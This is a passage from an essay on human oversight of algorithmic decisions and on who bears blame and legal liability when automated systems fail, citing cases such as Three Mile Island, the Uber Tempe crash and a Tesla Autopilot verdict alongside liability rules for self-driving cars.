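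Green would reverse the burden of proof. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and produce evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the case before the agency adopted the algorithm. To test its oversight, a benefits office might plant 50 known errors among 1,000 recommendations and count how many its staff correct. If they corrected only 7, the office could not honestly present their review as the main safeguard.

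One reply is that a person can hear objections as well as catch errors. Someone who loses a benefit can explain to an official that the computer's record is out of date, and the official can change the decision. This is a good argument for appeals, but appeals protect only people who know that something went wrong and have the energy to complain.

Another reply is to specify what effective oversight needs. Sarah Sterz and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, require an overseer to have enough power over the system, access to the relevant information, self-control and suitable intentions. Green could accept all of this, because he objects to policies that assume, without checking, that these conditions are met.

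Requiring proof in advance can also delay a useful system while staff keep making mistakes in work done by hand, so a fair review would compare the algorithm and its overseers with the existing process.

### Blaming the nearest person

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that after an accident, the human operator can absorb the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the company behind it. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

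Elish discusses the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but a light on the control panel suggested that it had closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the command to close. The panel misled the operators, who mistakenly cut back the emergency cooling. Elish also examines the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and pilots who had little practice at flying by hand in such conditions stalled the aircraft.

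The Tempe crash partly fits this account, because only the operator in the car was prosecuted, although investigators also faulted Uber, which had removed the second operator. Prosecutors found no basis in 2019 for criminal charges against Uber, but charged the operator with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

However, the operator would probably have stopped in time if she had been paying attention. She can still be partly to blame even if Uber is too. If operators never answered for inattention, they would also have less reason to pay attention.

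Blame can shift away from the person closest to an accident. After the two 737 MAX crashes, Boeing agreed in January 2021 to pay over $2.5 billion to resolve a US criminal charge that it had deceived regulators. A jury later acquitted the only employee prosecutors tried over the deception.

A fairer way to assign blame is to ask what each person knew, how much time they had and what they could have changed. The Lion Air pilots had never heard of MCAS, had little time and could have changed little. Uber's managers had months to restore the second operator. Courts and investigators can answer these questions only if someone kept the logs and recorded the design decisions and who approved them.

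### Moving liability from driver to maker

Road law has traditionally relied on having a driver to blame. Automated cars make this harder to justify, because a carmaker that invites people to stop watching the road can't sensibly blame them for not watching it. Countries have divided the responsibility in different ways.

| Rules | Who answers for the driving | What the person in the car still has to do |
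| --- | --- | --- |
| US driver assistance | Usually the driver, sometimes with the maker | Watch the road throughout |
| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | The company authorised to put the self-driving system on the road | Take over after a proper warning, and see to matters such as insurance |
| Germany's rules for automated driving | The vehicle's keeper is liable without fault, usually through an insurer; the driver can also be liable | Stay alert enough to take over when the car asks or the need is obvious |
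| California's rules for driverless cars since July 2026 | The manufacturer receives the police notice for a traffic violation | Nothing |

The British Act protects the person in the driving seat from prosecution for how the car drives itself. Under a separate 2018 law, the insurer pays the victim compensation and can then try to recover the money from the maker. The victim doesn't have to prove what was wrong with the software. The government plans to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

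When an automated car warns a person to take back control, the British Act keeps that person's legal protection in place for a transition period. Without this period, a maker could escape liability by sounding an alarm a second before a crash, which is less time than drivers typically need to take over. A person who ignores the warning can lose the protection.

When a car using driver assistance crashes, courts may have to divide the blame between the driver supervising the system and the company that designed it. In 2019, a Tesla on Autopilot ran through a junction in Florida and killed Naibel Benavides while the driver was reaching for a dropped phone. In August 2025, a jury found the driver 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It set compensation at $129 million, with Tesla responsible for about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against the company. Tesla argued that the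 driver alone was at fault because he had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the automatic speed control.

Making the manufacturer liable places responsibility on the party that can correct a fault in every car, rather than on a driver who can only watch one. It also gives the manufacturer a reason to restrict where the system operates. However, prices may rise, and manufacturers may hold back systems that would be safer than an ordinary driver.

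Weapons makers face much less of this pressure. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the US Supreme Court protected military contractors from many design-defect claims if the government had approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor had warned of dangers it knew about and the government did not. Responsibility for a strike by an autonomous weapon is therefore more likely to rest with the commander and the state. A commander can be tried for giving an unlawful order or for failing to prevent crimes by subordinates, but both offences depend on what the commander knew or should have known. If the weapon does something that nobody could reasonably have foreseen, there may be no individual a court can convict, and the victims' families may have to seek compensation from the government that deployed it.
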